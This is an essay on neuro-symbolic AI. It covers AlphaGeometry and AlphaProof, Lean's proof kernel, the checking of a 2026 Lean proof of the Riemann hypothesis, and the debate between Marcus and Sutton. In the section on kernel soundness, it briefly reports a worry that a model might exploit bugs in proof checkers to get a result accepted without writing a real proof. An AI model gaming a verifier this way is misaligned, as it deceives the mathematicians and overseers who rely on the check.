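AlphaGeometry, another DeepMind system, gives the network a smaller role. Its symbolic engine derives every conclusion it can from the known facts about a figure. If these conclusions don't include the statement to be proved, a language model suggests a new point or line to add. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for example, it helps to mark the midpoint of the third side, which splits the triangle into two halves with matching sides. The engine cannot add this point, but it can finish the proof once the model suggests it.

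### A language model that writes code or calls a solver

A language model can pass a calculation to an ordinary program. The model reads a question in words and writes a short program in Python, a common programming language. An interpreter runs the code and returns the result as text, which the model uses in its answer. *SymCode* (2025) describes a version for competition mathematics in which the model also receives any error message, corrects its code and tries again. This raised accuracy by up to 13.6 points on three sets of problems. The interpreter can detect a program that crashes, but not a working program that answers the wrong question.

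A model can use a solver in much the same way. A customer might write, "I'd like your fastest processor in the slim case." The model turns this into two more clauses, P and S. The solver finds that these cannot both be true alongside the six clauses it now has, and the model tells the customer which parts are incompatible. The solver checks the combinations, so the model only has to translate between English and clauses.

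The translation is the weak point, because a solver reasons correctly from whatever formula it gets, even a wrong one. In 2023 Doug Lenat, the founder of Cyc, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked GPT-3 to translate a question into Cyc's formal language. The question was whether somebody had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The result looked right at first, but it had the date touching the object. GPT-3 was an old model by then, and its successors are far better at formal languages, as their proofs show.

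### What a proof checker does

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a program in which people write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The hospital's first rule is enough for a three-line proof:

```
theorem infected (Fever Count Infection : Prop)
    (rule : Fever ∧ Count → Infection) (f : Fever) (c : Count) :
    Infection := rule ⟨f, c⟩
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces three statements, which could be about anything. The second lists what the theorem assumes: the rule that fever and a raised count together imply infection, a proof *f* that the patient has a fever, and a proof *c* that the count is raised. The third gives the conclusion, Infection, and the proof follows the sign :=.

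Lean treats every statement as a type and every proof of it as an object of that type, much as a programming language treats 7 as an object of the type "whole number". The small part of Lean that checks proofs, the kernel, works from the inside outwards:

1. *f* has type Fever and *c* has type Count, so the pair ⟨*f*, *c*⟩ has type "Fever ∧ Count".
2. "rule" accepts an object of type "Fever ∧ Count" and returns one of type Infection.
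3. The whole expression therefore has type Infection, which matches the conclusion, so the kernel accepts the proof.

If the pair were ⟨*c*, *f*⟩, the types would not match and the check would fail, although the order would make no difference to a doctor. The theorem assumes the rule, so the kernel does not check whether the rule is good medicine.

MYCIN's engine applied rules in a similar way, but it also had to find the rules that led to an answer. The kernel only checks a finished proof, so nobody has to trust whatever found it, whether a mathematician, a search program or a neural network that guesses.

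AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in 2024, treats proving a theorem as a game like Go. The position is a list of what remains to prove, and a move is a line of Lean. The network suggests lines, Lean rejects each one or returns the new list, and completed proofs become training data. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils (Avigad, 2025, *Is Mathematics Obsolete?*). A second version of AlphaGeometry solved a fourth, and the combined result was enough for a silver medal. People had translated the problems into Lean beforehand, and some of the solutions took up to three days, while contestants get nine hours in all.

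General-purpose language models soon learned to write Lean without a special search program. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes a model with no specific training in theorem proving that converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input.

### Checking the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns a function whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's language model. It consisted of 175,187 files of Lean, about 17 million lines, with no paper to explain it. No one could have checked it by reading. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities of Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the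 proof as correct on four grounds.

The statement had to be right, and it is easy to get one wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. But whole numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement, though it would never accept a proof of it. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had written it long before there was a proof to fit it to, and experts had examined it.

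The code also had to compile, and dozens of people reported that it did. Compiling code that large can be hard. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, the mathematician who writes the Xena blog ran out of memory trying to compile it and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.

The code then had to prove that statement, not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's files with a separate file containing only Mathlib's version, and both found them identical. The comparison matters because people easily assume that code attached to a theorem proves it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. By Xena's count, about 38 of those sets of code did not include a statement of the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not said that they did.

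Finally, the kernel had to accept the proof, and the kernel itself had to be sound. AI models had become good at finding bugs, and in the summer of 2026 they found several in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that a model might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has not seen a model attempt this unless somebody asked it to. Developers responded by writing more kernels, since separately written programs are unlikely to share a mistake. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, explains that Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision, and proved that con-leche is consistent if standard set theory is.

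So Claude helped to write both the proof and one of the programs that checked it. This is less worrying because con-leche was not the only check. Lean's official kernel had verified con-leche's own proof, and kernels by other programmers also accepted Alpöge's files.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and described them in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He reports that all 175,187 files compiled, that Lean's kernel accepted every one, and that an independent kernel accepted the 1,484,729 declarations on which the results depend. He also checked the axioms, the statements that the proof assumes without proving, and found only Lean's three standard ones. This check is essential because anyone could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in one line by declaring it an axiom.

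Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. All six kernels that Rubinstein tried accepted it. Alpöge had already said he suspected that most of his version was unnecessary. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he admitted the widely repeated length of 250,000 pages was a joke and the true figure was about 60,000.

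Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof in ordinary mathematical language, with help from several AI systems. The draft of 22 November was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements without proving them. Mathematicians were therefore certain the theorem was true some time before they understood why.

### Whether the symbolic parts do essential work

Marcus wrote his doctorate under Steven Pinker on the mistakes children make with past tenses, and has argued since 2001 that networks need explicit variables and rules. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he starts from the premise that networks learn well but generalise poorly, while symbolic systems do the reverse. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026), Belle and Marcus call hybrids of the two the most promising route to systems that combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning.

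In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which helps for a while, until a more general method with far more computing power overtakes those programs. His examples come from chess, Go, speech and vision. In 2025 he told Nature that adding a more manually crafted, symbolic element was "probably a mistake".

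Sutton's essay criticizes reliance on expert knowledge, though it is often taken as an attack on symbolic AI. He names two methods that keep improving with more computation, learning and search, and search is one of the oldest symbolic techniques. His first example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 through massive search, with learning playing no large part. Avigad, a logician, counts the same match as a landmark for symbolic AI. Satisfiability solvers also fit Sutton's lesson well in that they have no built-in knowledge of chips or access rules. They fit it less well in that better algorithms mattered at least as much to their progress as faster machines.

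Rodney Brooks, whose robots Vera and Simon had called symbol systems, answered Sutton within days. In *A Better Lesson*, he points out that people still design a great deal into networks. Convolutional layers, for instance, exist because somebody knew that an object stays the same object when it moves across a picture. Sutton also mentions convolution, but as an example of how little human design remains in networks.

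Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun object to symbols inside the machine. In a 2021 article with Yoshua Bengio, they argued that patterns of activity generalise automatically in a way that symbols do not. If the patterns for Tuesday and Thursday are similar, most of what the network learns about one carries over to the other, while two separate symbols have nothing in common until somebody writes a rule. LeCun has also called neuro-symbolic approaches "incompatible" with how networks learn. Backpropagation cannot work directly through logic, which has no gradients, but AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem by using search to produce training examples.

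The most useful evidence comes from comparing systems that have a symbolic part with similar ones that don't.

| Test | With the symbolic part | Network alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at Go, AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 5,185 | 3,055 |
| 30 olympiad geometry problems, 2024 | 25 (AlphaGeometry) | 0 (GPT-4) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Grok 4, 2025 | 38.6% | 25.4% |
| Mathematical Olympiad, six problems | 4 (AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, 2024) | 5 (OpenAI and Google models, 2025) |

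The Go result is the clearest because the same network was tested with and without search. The gap of 2,130 rating points implies that the network alone would win, on average, fewer than one game in 200,000 against the full program. This is consistent with Sutton's argument for search.

On its own, AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine solved 14 of the 30 problems. It solved 18 with human-written rules for adding points, and 25 with the trained network. Marcus can cite the engine's 14 against GPT-4's 0, while Sutton can cite the network's large advantage over the human-written rules at adding points, the one step that needed invention.

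The Grok result is weak evidence. Scientific American reports that the tools included web search as well as code execution, so some of the gain may have come from looking up answers.

The Olympiad result is the strongest evidence against Marcus's view. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google wrote their solutions in ordinary English, without Lean and within the contestants' time limit, and did better than the hybrid had a year earlier. The problems differed between the two years, but the hybrid had also needed translators and extra days. The 2025 result shows that a network can do the reasoning those problems require without a symbolic engine.

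Even so, a program that runs without a symbolic part may have been trained with one. In 2024 DeepMind researchers trained a network to play chess at grandmaster level without any search. It learned from positions that Stockfish, a leading chess program, had evaluated by searching ahead, so it had in effect learned to reproduce the results of search.

Symbolic parts can also reduce the data a system needs. Jiayuan Mao, who worked with Kaelbling at MIT, used a network to recognise objects in a picture and a symbolic program to answer questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. She told Nature that a pure network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy and that her system needs a tenth as many. This matters much more for robots, whose training examples are hard to collect, than for a company that can train on most of the internet.

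Part of the dispute is over what counts as neuro-symbolic. Marcus's *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* applies the term to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, because a leaked copy of its source contained a large block of IF-THEN code with 486 branch points. By that standard almost any product with a neural network in it would qualify, because ordinary software always surrounds the network. Vera and Simon similarly stretched "symbol" to cover the neural network ALVINN, and their claim became uninformative for the same reason. Asking what a particular part does is more informative. In Claude Code, the model gets feedback from an interpreter and tests on whether its program works, and this feedback seems far more important than the branches.

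The Riemann proof is easier to judge by this standard. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, credits Alpöge's guidance, Lean, and Mathlib's more than two million lines, which at least hundreds of people wrote over several years. He is right that Mathlib is a huge store of explicit knowledge, of the sort Feigenbaum and Lenat hoped to build. It succeeded where Cyc struggled because mathematicians can agree on exact definitions. But Marcus also calls Lean a "solving system", which overstates its role. Lean could detect wrong steps for Claude, and the kernel made the result certain, but Claude and Alpöge had to find the steps. Nobody has reported how far the same effort would have got without Lean, so we don't know how much Lean helped in finding the proof.

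Marcus doubts that the method will spread far, because few subjects allow formal checking. This seems true of negotiating a contract or diagnosing a patient, where nobody can write down exactly what a right answer is. It is less true of software, since the zlib proof was about a program people already used, and Amazon's billion daily queries check whether access rules do what customers intended. But programmers still have to state what their software should do, and for most software nobody has written that down.
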